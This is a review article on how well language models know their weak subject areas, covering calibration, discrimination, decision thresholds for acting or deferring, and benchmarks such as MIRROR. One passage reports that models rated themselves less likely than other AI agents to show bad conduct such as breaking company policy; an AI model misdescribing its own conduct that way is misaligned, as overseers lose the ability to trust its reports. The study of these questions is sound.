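# Language models' knowledge of their own weaknesses and how confidently they act as agents

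## Self-knowledge, confidence and the choice to act

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. It works as an agent when it also chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, searching the web or calling another program. A model may get most arithmetic right and most legal questions wrong, and models can partly predict such differences when asked. This raises the question of why a model that can tell it is weaker at law than at arithmetic would attempt a legal task as readily as an arithmetic one. Interest in the question grew after Wang (2026) reported in *MIRROR* that sixteen models had some knowledge of their weak subjects but often went ahead with tasks in them anyway.

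An agent usually has alternatives to acting alone. Wang's tests let a model use a calculator, search the web, ask an expert or flag the question for human review, and one version offered a small guaranteed reward for skipping the question. Researchers say a model abstains when it gives no answer, defers when it leaves the decision to someone else, and escalates when it passes the task to a tool or a person.

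A domain is a subject or skill area, and a weak domain is one where a model's average accuracy is low. Each study sets its own cut-off. Wang counts a domain as weak when the model's accuracy there is below the model's median across domains, so even an excellent model has weak domains. Such a model may be right to act even in its worst domain if it succeeds there nine times in ten.

### Calibration and discrimination

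A confidence estimate is a probability of success. Researchers either ask the model to state it or read it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected both kinds from the same models, using a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" for the stated estimates. Most studies ask for confidence in an existing answer, but an agent deciding whether to start a task can use only an estimate made in advance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for confidence before the model had tried the task.

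Confidence estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. If a model gives 0.60 confidence to each of a hundred answers and sixty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Overconfidence is the average predicted success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

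*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes two extreme cases that show calibration and discrimination are separate properties. A person who gets half of all answers right and gives every answer a probability of .50 has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the estimates don't help identify the mistakes. A person who gives .41 to every correct answer and .40 to every wrong one has very poor calibration but perfect discrimination, because any cutoff between the two numbers separates the correct answers from the wrong ones.

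One can therefore correct calibration without changing discrimination, because rescaling the estimates leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as they stay in the same order. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they rescaled their models' raw output scores, using 1,000 questions kept apart from the main experiment, until confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. Improving discrimination is much harder, because rescaling can't add information about which answers are wrong. In practice, models are often poorly calibrated but still have some ability to discriminate. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested on 1,140 Python programming tasks overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they could not.

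A single AUROC can obscure the difference between knowing which domain is weak and knowing which answers within a domain are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of arithmetic questions and 35 percent of law questions right, and states a confidence of 0.95 for every arithmetic question and 0.70 for every law question. Its confidence never varies within a subject, so the AUROC for each subject is 0.5. Pooling a hundred questions from each subject raises the AUROC to 0.73, entirely because of the difference between the subjects.

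The two kinds of knowledge support different policies. An agent that knows only which subjects it is weak in can hand over all its law questions, but it then loses the 35 in a hundred that it would have answered correctly. It still gets 20 in a hundred arithmetic questions wrong, because it can't tell which ones they are. An agent that knows which individual questions it is likely to get wrong could hand over just those, in either subject.

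A model that knows a subject well also doesn't necessarily know which of its answers in that subject are right. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and sorted the subjects into six groups. Applied and professional subjects had the lowest average accuracy, 82.8 percent, but the best discrimination, with an AUROC of .750. Humanities had the highest accuracy, 92.2 percent, and an AUROC of .688. Within individual models, accuracy in a group was almost unrelated to discrimination in that group. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a respectable overall AUROC of .712, but it scored .889 on applied subjects and .485, about chance, on natural science. Cacioli warns that most single-model profiles are unreliable, but this gap is too wide to be explained by sampling noise.

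### Monitoring and control

Even an excellent estimate is useful only if something acts on it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out the terms that studies of language models now borrow. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, continues or ends an action. The paper compares monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control returns no information by itself, so a system that controls itself also needs a way to monitor itself.

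Nelson and Narens also describe a system that can monitor a process but not control it. They add that monitoring can matter even when it is inaccurate, because a system may still act on it. For an agent, stating a confidence of 0.70 before a task is monitoring, and starting the task or calling a tool is control. These terms don't imply that a language model contains two physical levels. Kumaran and colleagues use a similar two-stage scheme, in which the system forms a confidence and then compares it with a threshold. They offer it as an account of what the system does and make no claim about how the network does it.

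Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a person's self-judgement was wrong or they failed to act on it. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which students were supposed to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test. They then recalled only 49 percent of the items. They may have misjudged their memories or stopped studying before they felt sure, and the recall score is consistent with both explanations.

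Koriat and Goldsmith measured monitoring (judging whether an answer is right) separately from control (deciding whether to give it), and much of the later work on language models uses the same design. They gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, the students had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second, they could skip questions, and they won or lost money on the answers they gave. The answers they volunteered had an average first-round confidence of .89, compared with .29 for those they withheld. On the version of the test where students had to produce the answers themselves, confidence had a rank correlation of .97 with volunteering an answer but only .87 with the answer being correct. Their control was therefore close to perfect, and most of their remaining errors came from monitoring.

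### The decision threshold

How confident should an agent be before it goes ahead? That depends on the payoffs. Let *g* be the gain from success, *l* the loss from failure (written as a positive number) and *d* the value of declining. If the probability of success is *p*, going ahead is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. This is more than *d* when *p*(*g* + *l*) is more than *l* + *d*, so the agent should go ahead when

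*p* > (*l* + *d*) / (*g* + *l*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Wang's skipping option provides a check on it. A correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1, and skipping always earns 1, so the threshold is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. With a 0.5 chance of being correct, answering is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point on average, the same as skipping.

This reasoning is older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the general result to Chow (1970). In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor choosing between withholding treatment, ordering a test first, and treating immediately. Ordering a test first corresponds to an agent using a tool or asking someone before it acts.

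The formula above also covers that middle option if *d* is the value of the best alternative to going ahead alone. If the payoffs are +1 and −1, and an expert who is always right charges 0.20, asking is worth 0.80. The threshold for working alone then rises from 0.5 to (1 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.9. An agent should therefore be much more reluctant to proceed alone when it can get reliable help for a small fee.

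Experiments have used a wide range of payoffs. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) varied the stakes on four-option questions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) deducted nine points for a wrong answer and told the model to answer only if it was more than 90 percent confident, which is the same threshold the formula gives.

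| Source of the payoffs | Success | Failure | Declining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, skipping option | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Barkan and colleagues | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Koriat and Goldsmith, high stakes | +1 | −10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* | +1 | −9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wu and colleagues, high risk | +1 | −8 | 0 | 0.89 |
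| Wu and colleagues, low risk | +8 | −1 | 0 | 0.11 |

In the low-risk case, a blind guess among four options succeeds with probability 0.25, above the 0.11 threshold, so refusing is a mistake for a model. The 0.91 threshold for Koriat and Goldsmith is slightly too high, because they promised the students that nobody would have to pay a net loss.

Many tests of language models give credit for correct answers and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so *l* and *d* are both zero. The threshold is then zero, and the best policy is to answer every question. As Moon explains, following work by Kalai and colleagues, such grading rewards guessing. A model that learned to guess under such grading might also guess in work where failure has serious consequences.

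The formula requires the true probability of success, but an agent has only its estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule, which gives a model a reason to abstain below a threshold but doesn't help it work out whether it is below that threshold. The arithmetic and law model from above illustrates what happens when the estimate is wrong. If clients offer it jobs worth +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for declining, the threshold is 0.5.

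| | True success | Stated success | Expected payoff per job, by the stated figure | Actual average payoff per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Law | 0.35 | 0.70 | +0.40 | −0.30 |

The model ranks its two subjects correctly and applies the rule correctly to its stated figures. Because both figures are above 0.5, it accepts every job and loses an average of 0.30 per law job. With equal numbers of offers in each subject, it still makes 0.15 per offer overall, so someone who watched only the total might never notice that declining the law work would double it.

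Lowering both estimates by the same amount, anywhere between 0.20 and 0.45, would stop the losses, because the estimate for law would fall below the threshold and the estimate for arithmetic would stay above it. The ranking would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.73.

A change in the payoffs can have the same effect. If the expert who charges 0.20 is available, the threshold of 0.9 falls between the two stated figures. Using the same inflated estimates, the model now hands its law jobs to the expert. It still does the arithmetic jobs alone, although its true probability of 0.80 means it should hand those over too. With payoffs of +8 and −1, it should accept both kinds of job, and the overconfidence does no harm. An inflated estimate changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true probability and the stated one.

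This qualifies Koriat and Goldsmith's claim that discrimination is the critical quality and calibration is secondary. Their claim holds for someone who can move the cut-off to suit their estimates, as the person with estimates of .40 and .41 would have to do. But when the payoffs fix the cut-off and the agent takes its own estimates at face value, calibration alone can decide the outcome.

### Three explanations

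Any of three reasons may explain why an agent acts in a domain where it should not, and each calls for a different remedy.

**The estimate is too high.** The arithmetic and law model has only this problem, since it compares its estimate with the right threshold. Barkan and colleagues argue that the same is true of the models they tested. They offered each model a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and recorded the model's stated probability of success and its decision. The decisions were roughly what a rational agent would choose if those probabilities were correct, but the probabilities were too high. On this account, better calibration should lead directly to better choices.

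**The threshold for acting is wrong or doesn't change with the stakes.** An agent might accurately judge that it has a 0.35 chance of succeeding at a law task, yet go ahead as though failure had no consequences. Researchers can detect this by changing the payoffs while keeping the questions the same. Moon tested twelve open models of modest size this way. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

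Moon recognises that a model using the threshold consistently could still give that flat response, since it would abstain at both settings if its confidence in nearly every answer were below 0.5. The result without the extra line is harder to explain, because the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Consistent use of a threshold cannot produce that drop unless the threshold itself changes the model's beliefs.

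**The estimate plays no part in the choice.** In this case, the agent would give a low estimate of its success on legal tasks if asked, and would respect the stakes if offered them as a plain gamble, but it does not use either ability when a legal task arrives. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They tested models with payoffs under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the safest choice. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions, but 93 to 99 percent of the time when given the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer. They could weigh stakes, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to solve a problem and judge their own answer.

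Koriat and Goldsmith separate much the same factors in people, under the names monitoring effectiveness, response criterion and control sensitivity. A single choice cannot distinguish these factors. An agent that puts its chance of success at 0.70 and requires at least 0.5 accepts the law job. An agent that puts its chance at 0.35 and requires only 0.3 also accepts it, as does one that accepts every job it is offered. Studies that record only actions and outcomes therefore cannot rule out any of the three explanations. Wang makes the same point about the *MIRROR* results, which do not show whether models lack self-knowledge when they act or have it but do not use it.

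Recording a model's stated confidence alongside its action helps only if the model acts on that stated confidence, and it may not. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence and confidence read from the output probabilities each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, and that both only partly captured a richer signal inside the network. A model could report a confidence of 0.70 but act on a different internal estimate. To test this, some researchers have altered the internal signal directly and checked whether the action changes.

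## How well models predict the subjects they are weak in

In an early study that later work builds on, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The models could do this to some extent on new kinds of question, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated. A model's sense of what it knows may therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar material.

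### Telling right answers from wrong ones

To compare subjects, Cacioli tested 33 models on 250 questions from each of the six groups of MMLU subjects. The models were eight Claude models from Anthropic, seven Gemini and five Gemma models from Google, five models from OpenAI, four Qwen models from Alibaba, three from DeepSeek, and GLM-5 from Zhipu. Cacioli asked each question in a new conversation, using a prompt that requested a letter from A to D and a confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"), without telling the model to reason first. The table gives the AUROC for each group, both averaged over all 33 models and separately for five of them.

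| Group of subjects | Mean of 33 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | .750 | .847 | .843 | .841 | .818 | .585 |
| Factual recall | .703 | .818 | .682 | .773 | .778 | .674 |
| Social and moral | .697 | .873 | .814 | .776 | .747 | .528 |
| Humanities | .688 | .704 | .785 | .764 | .640 | .573 |
| Natural science | .662 | .758 | .694 | .640 | .649 | .598 |
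| Formal reasoning | .655 | .743 | .745 | .645 | .539 | .569 |

Confidence was most informative in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90 percent of the time. The order of the groups in between is uncertain. Cacioli's untested hypothesis is that an applied question often depends on one specific fact, and lacking that fact may leave a clear trace inside the model, whereas in a formal problem plausible steps can still lead to a wrong answer.

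Single-model profiles are unreliable largely because strong models make few mistakes on MMLU. Half of the 198 combinations of model and group contain 20 errors or fewer. GPT-5.4's figure for formal reasoning is .539, but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between .452 and .631. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the pattern across groups in one half barely resembled the pattern in the other, with a median correlation of .16.

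Overall differences between models are more reliable. The Claude models averaged .777 and the Gemma models .573. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored .498, no better than chance.

A model's AUROC can rise without the model getting better at doubting its mistakes. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC rose from .565 to .771, mostly because the newer model correctly answered 83 percent of the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of 70 or more. On the questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was 91. Claude Opus 4.5 improved in a different way, by lowering its confidence from 89 to 81 on the confident errors that it repeated from Opus 4.1.

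The format of the question also matters. Twenty of the models had taken another test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their discrimination on that test did not predict their AUROC on MMLU (the rank correlation was .00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 percent of its correct answers on that test, yet its numerical confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of .769. The two tests used different questions, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, a model with informative confidence numbers may not be good at deciding which answers to keep.

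### Naming the weak subject

These AUROC figures measure discrimination within a group of subjects, and Cacioli's data give only an indirect hint about whether models know which group is weak. A model that is less confident in its weaker subjects should have a higher AUROC for all questions pooled than within each subject, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and law. Averaged over the 33 models, the pooled AUROC is .697 and the mean of the six group figures is .693. Differences in confidence between the groups therefore add almost nothing to the pooled figure. However, average accuracy varied by less than ten percentage points between groups, so there was little difference to detect.

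In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in 20 MMLU subjects, then compared the estimates with the models' results. The models ranged from the small, old Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

Yin and colleagues separated two kinds of error. The bias is a model's average overconfidence across subjects, and it is negative when the model underestimates itself. The shape error measures the model's mistakes about how subjects differ, after removing the bias. A model that estimates 0.60 for law and 0.80 for arithmetic, when the true figures are 0.70 and 0.90, has a bias of −0.10 and a shape error of zero.

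| Model | Actual accuracy | Bias | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | +0.202 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +0.251 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.008 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −0.059 | 0.106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −0.225 | 0.129 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.2% | −0.374 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −0.682 | 0.103 |

All ten models with accuracy above 88 percent underestimated themselves, and seven of the other eight overestimated themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimated its accuracy at about 25 percent on average, the rate expected from random guessing among four options.

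The shape errors can't support the conclusion that stronger models know their weak subjects better, though they seem to show it. Each session spread 50 questions over 20 subjects, so a model's "actual accuracy" in a subject rested on only a few answers. Suppose a model is right 93 percent of the time in every subject and predicts this correctly. With three questions per subject, luck alone produces an average error of about 0.11, close to GPT-5.5's shape error of 0.106.

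The three weakest models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, have accuracy fairly near 50 percent, so they can be compared with a flat guess of 50 percent for every subject. That guess was wrong by about 0.26 on average. The models' shape errors were between 0.25 and 0.27, so their estimates of the differences between subjects were of little or no use.

Yin and colleagues also tried using the profiles to predict results on new questions, in six setups where a model could reason in steps and call tools. The model's own subject estimates predicted better than a single overall accuracy figure for all subjects in only one setup. Accuracy measured on four earlier questions per subject beat the single figure in only two.

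Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report a much clearer result in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models to predict their own results on nine tests. Eight covered behaviour, such as giving in to a user who pushes back or breaking a company's policy, and the ninth covered ability, measured as accuracy in each MMLU subject. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 3.7 Plus. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before the answer.

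For the ability test, Blandfort and Pawar measured accuracy on 20 questions per subject and kept 23 subjects for the final comparison. The table shows the correlation between different predictions and a model's real accuracy across subjects. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with accuracy, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with actual accuracy |
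|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the subject | +0.06 |
| The model, comparing itself on two subjects at a time | +0.29 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the questions | +0.43 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | +0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | +0.62 |
| Average measured accuracy of other models | +0.83 |

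Given only a description, the models could barely predict which subjects they would do badly in. Subjects that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others, which is why other models' results predicted so well. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in subject accuracy was specific to one model. A model could therefore have done well just by predicting which subjects are hard for AI in general. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the models about AI agents in general, using the same descriptions, the correlation was still only +0.10.

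Models' predictions improved a good deal when they saw the questions. This is encouraging for agents, which usually see a task before deciding whether to do it. It also means asking a model to list its weak subjects is a poor substitute for asking about the task at hand. In Wang's *MIRROR*, models showed some knowledge of their weak subjects, but the tests were different and included tasks that mix several domains.

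### Overconfidence that averages can hide

A model's confidence can be informative on one set of questions and useless on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) used five short tasks to look for such gaps in eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 Next 80B and Gemma 3 27B. Some tasks required a confidence rating, while others involved finding errors in an argument or a worked solution. A panel of 69 people answered a smaller selection of the same items.

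The main finding is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best of the eight models on one set of questions and worst on another. On 24 questions with a confidence scale from 1 to 10, its confidence followed its accuracy fairly well, and it scored 88 out of 100. On 12 factual questions with a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 41. It gave eleven answers a confidence of 100 and the other 95, although the automatic scoring marked four of the twelve as wrong. Oliveira points out that a system that asked for help whenever confidence fell below 80 would have caught none of those errors.

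The unvarying confidence is real, but the 47-point gap between the scores is less meaningful than it looks. One score comes from a correlation, while the other measures squared errors in confidence and then subtracts up to 30 points if confidence hardly varies. Oliveira chose the rules for those deductions after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices gave gaps from 30 to 56 points. The automatic scoring also wrongly counted a correct answer about the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics as one of Flash's four errors, because the answer included a winner's middle initial.

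The two tasks also differed in their questions and confidence scales. Given Cacioli's finding that discrimination on one test didn't predict discrimination on another, the scale could be part of the reason for the gap. None of the five tasks met both of Oliveira's own reliability standards, and four fell far short on one of them. The study is therefore good evidence that one model's confidence stayed near 100 on one set of facts, but it provides little evidence about how common such gaps are or which subjects they affect.

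*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash et al., 2025) reported a more extreme case. It compared people with chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, on several kinds of task, one of which was recognising hand-drawn sketches, as in Pictionary. Gemini correctly identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but afterwards it estimated that it had got an average of 14.40 right. This result comes from an older model on a visual task, so it may not be typical of current models on written questions.

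One possible cause of such blind spots is that a model's confidence follows how strongly it favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering them. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their actual accuracy. In other subjects, it followed their consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one answer over the others.

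The consistency of a model's answers is often a useful guide to how well it knows a subject, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked the same question again. Consistency is misleading when the model has learned something false. For example, a model that has learned an outdated legal rule may give the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence. If it made many such mistakes in a subject, it could not recognise from the consistency of its answers that it was weak there.

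### Knowledge of oneself or of what is hard for AI

When a model predicts its failures, it may rely on information about itself or on general cues about difficulty. A question about an obscure treaty, for example, looks hard to almost anyone. Blandfort and Pawar separated these possibilities by asking the same question about the model itself and about capable AI agents in general.

Across all nine tests, a model that saw the exact test items predicted its own results with an average correlation of +0.24. It did no worse when asked about AI agents in general instead of itself (+0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched its results better, at +0.35, but this comparison is slightly unfair because averaging reduces random error. In a fairer test that used a single model's predictions, the correlation was +0.27 with its own results and +0.25 with other models' results.

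The eight tests of conduct should be considered separately, because a model may misdescribe its conduct for reasons that don't apply to its accuracy. On tests where a high rate meant bad conduct, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. This favorable bias does not explain the failure to predict weak MMLU subjects, because the models that predicted their accuracy from descriptions underestimated it on average.

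In a preliminary analysis, Blandfort and Pawar found one sign that a model's predictions contain information specific to that model. They showed six models some MMLU questions and asked each to predict how another named model would do. The predictions matched the predicting model's own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that reading a question triggers some of the same processing as answering it, which affects the prediction no matter which model is named. On the 23 subjects kept for the final comparison, however, the match with a model's own accuracy was only 0.03 higher than the match with other models' accuracy.

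Moran, Whiting and Yao reached a similar conclusion from individual questions in *LLM Metacognition*, a study for the company Pareto. They tested 19 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, on SQuAD, a test that normally asks a model questions about a Wikipedia passage it is given. They removed the passage, so the model had to rely on memory, and asked whether it thought it could answer correctly. The model gave its reasoning and then said yes or no.

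Moran and colleagues found that a single scale of difficulty explained 55 percent of the variance in the models' replies. Each question has a place on the scale, and each model has a cut-off beyond which its answer is no. A second factor explained another 30 percent, but they found a factor almost as large after scrambling the questions, so they treated the second factor as an artefact of the method.

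They then tested whether changing only the cut-off could turn one model's replies into another's. In Mistral-7B, which was not among the 19, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated yes from no. They could match each of the 19 models' replies about 80 percent of the time by shifting the activity different amounts along that direction. Part of that match comes from reproducing how often each model says yes.

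Moran and colleagues take the shared scale as evidence that the models aren't assessing their own abilities. But if models tend to fail on the same questions, models with perfect self-knowledge would also say no to the same questions. Blandfort and Pawar's 4 percent figure suggests that models do largely share their failures, at least when failures are grouped by subject.

A better argument for their view is that more accurate models did not say yes more often, and average confidence had almost no relation to average accuracy across the 19 models. If a model knew its own ability, its cut-off for saying yes should reflect that ability. With only 19 models, a modest relation could have gone undetected, but the result fits the wide range of biases that Yin and colleagues found among models of similar accuracy.

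Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a related objection to studies that ask a model to predict labels researchers have derived from its internal activity. They trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these predicted the labels as well as the model did. The model's success therefore did not require access to its own workings. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that language models monitor their own thinking.

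An agent can predict its weaknesses from general knowledge of which subjects are hard, except where its own abilities don't match that pattern. Knowing that organic chemistry is hard is enough for a model that does badly at it. General knowledge will mislead a model that has had special training in chemistry, or one with a gap that other models do not share.

### Low estimates of general ability

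Recent models often underestimate their general abilities when asked about them. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments on the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Without the instructions that normally tell them what they are, the models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier. Recent models also underestimated their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from its smallest tier, gave themselves similar scores.

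Variengien then let the models use the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of that small change came from the models working out how recent their training data was and assuming they were released after that date. Variengien suggests that a model's view of itself may come mainly from text about earlier, weaker AI systems, and little from its own successes in training.

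Models can estimate their accuracy in each subject well when they are given a record of their results. Yin and colleagues told three models the subject of each of 398 questions and whether the answer was correct, then asked them to estimate accuracy by subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates were off by 0.005 on average, compared with 0.684 without the record. GPT-5.5's average error was 0.011, compared with 0.142. The models could therefore do the calculation, but without the record they lacked the information for it.

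These low general estimates can be consistent with findings of overconfidence, such as the inflated predictions on coding tasks that Barkan and colleagues reported. In Blandfort and Pawar's ability test, models underestimated their accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points when given a description of an MMLU subject, but overestimated it by 7 points when shown the actual questions. Their predictions about AI agents in general moved in the same direction, from 15 points below the models' real accuracy to 5 points above it.

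When asked a general question about its abilities, a model probably draws on what it has learned about AI systems, much of which is out of date. When asked about a specific question, it probably draws on the question itself and the answer it is inclined to give, and a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. The difficulty of the tasks also matters. Yin and colleagues found that models that got nearly everything right usually underestimated themselves, while most of the weaker models overestimated themselves. A model that underestimates itself on easy exam questions could still overestimate itself on difficult programming work.

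The wording can also make models underestimate themselves on single questions. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For each fact, the model chose a value and marked it as known or as a guess. GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the facts correctly but marked only 38 percent as known. It was right on 61 percent of the facts it marked as guesses, far above the chance rate of about 27 percent. These figures imply that it was right on nearly all the facts it marked as known. GPT-5 seems to have treated "knowing" as near-certainty, so it could still be overconfident when it has to give a probability.

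An agent can therefore hold two estimates that contradict each other. For example, it might estimate its overall accuracy on some kind of work at 70 percent, but be 95 percent confident of each job when it sees the details. They can't both be right, because its average confidence over many jobs should equal its overall accuracy. If the payoffs set the threshold for accepting a job at 80 percent, the agent would decline every job if it used the general estimate, but accept every job, including those in its weakest subject, if it used the job-by-job estimates.

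## What agents do in their weak domains: the MIRROR benchmark

Wang published *MIRROR* in April 2026 to test whether models' knowledge of their weak subjects affects how they act as agents. The benchmark measures accuracy and confidence in eight domains, then sets tasks in which a model can do each part alone, use a tool or defer. Telling models their own scores barely changed how often they worked alone and failed in weak domains. Those failures fell sharply only when an external rule prevented the model from handling its weak domains itself. Wang concludes that models fail at control rather than monitoring. The data don't establish this, partly because several of the benchmark's measures don't capture what their names suggest.

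### Questions, models and five measures of confidence

The 5,000 questions cover eight domains, with 625 in each: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions. Wang kept a question only if at least two of three checking models agreed on the correct answer.

The sixteen models came from eight labs. Most have open weights, including several sizes of Llama, and the only leading proprietary model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang ran the experiments between January and March 2026, so they don't cover models released later that year.

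Wang put the questions to the models in five ways, each meant to reveal confidence through behaviour.

| Measure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Bet | Answers, then stakes 1 to 10 points, which it wins if right and loses if wrong |
| Skip | Answers for +3 if right and −1 if wrong, or skips for a certain +1 |
| Choice of difficulty | Picks a harder question (+5 or −3) or an easier one (+1 or 0) |
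| Tools | Answers, with the option of a calculator, a web search, an expert or human review |
| Plain answer | Answers with no further instructions, while Wang counts hedges, caveats and length |

The bets reveal less about a model's confidence than they seem to. A stake of *w* points changes the score by *w*(2*p* − 1) on average, where *p* is the chance of being right. A model that maximized its average score would stake all 10 points whenever *p* was above 0.5 and only 1 whenever it was below, so it would bet the same at 0.55 as at 0.95. Wang acknowledges that this scoring rule doesn't reward reporting probabilities honestly, and reports other scores alongside it.

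If the five measures reflected one underlying confidence, they should tend to agree. Wang reports average rank correlations between them of 0.356 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.165 for Qwen3 235B, and −0.061 to 0.110 for six other models. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, but it is hard to say that a model knows its weak domains when its bets, skips and hedges point to different domains.

### New domains, mixed domains and feedback

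Wang also tested whether a model's confidence matches its ability in a domain when that domain is hidden inside another kind of task. The score is the average rank correlation between accuracy in the hidden domain and confidence on the task, ignoring the sign. It ranged from 0.019 to 0.175 across eleven models. Because the sign is ignored, random noise also produces a positive score, as does confidence that falls as accuracy rises, so these scores show little or no transfer of self-knowledge to such tasks.

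Wang gave the models tasks that mix two domains and asked each model how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it would answer correctly. The error is the gap between confidence and result on the mixed task, minus the corresponding gap for one of the domains alone. On 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of domains, the models' errors ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, with a mean of 0.529. The error was largest for tasks that paired linguistic and social questions (0.728) and smallest for those that paired procedural and social questions (0.216).

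Wang describes this as overconfidence in every model, but the measure doesn't distinguish estimates that are too high from those that are too low. It can also be large for a well-calibrated model. An answer is either right or wrong, so an estimate of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, even if the model is right exactly half the time. More generally, perfectly calibrated estimates of *p* are off by 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never more than 0.5.

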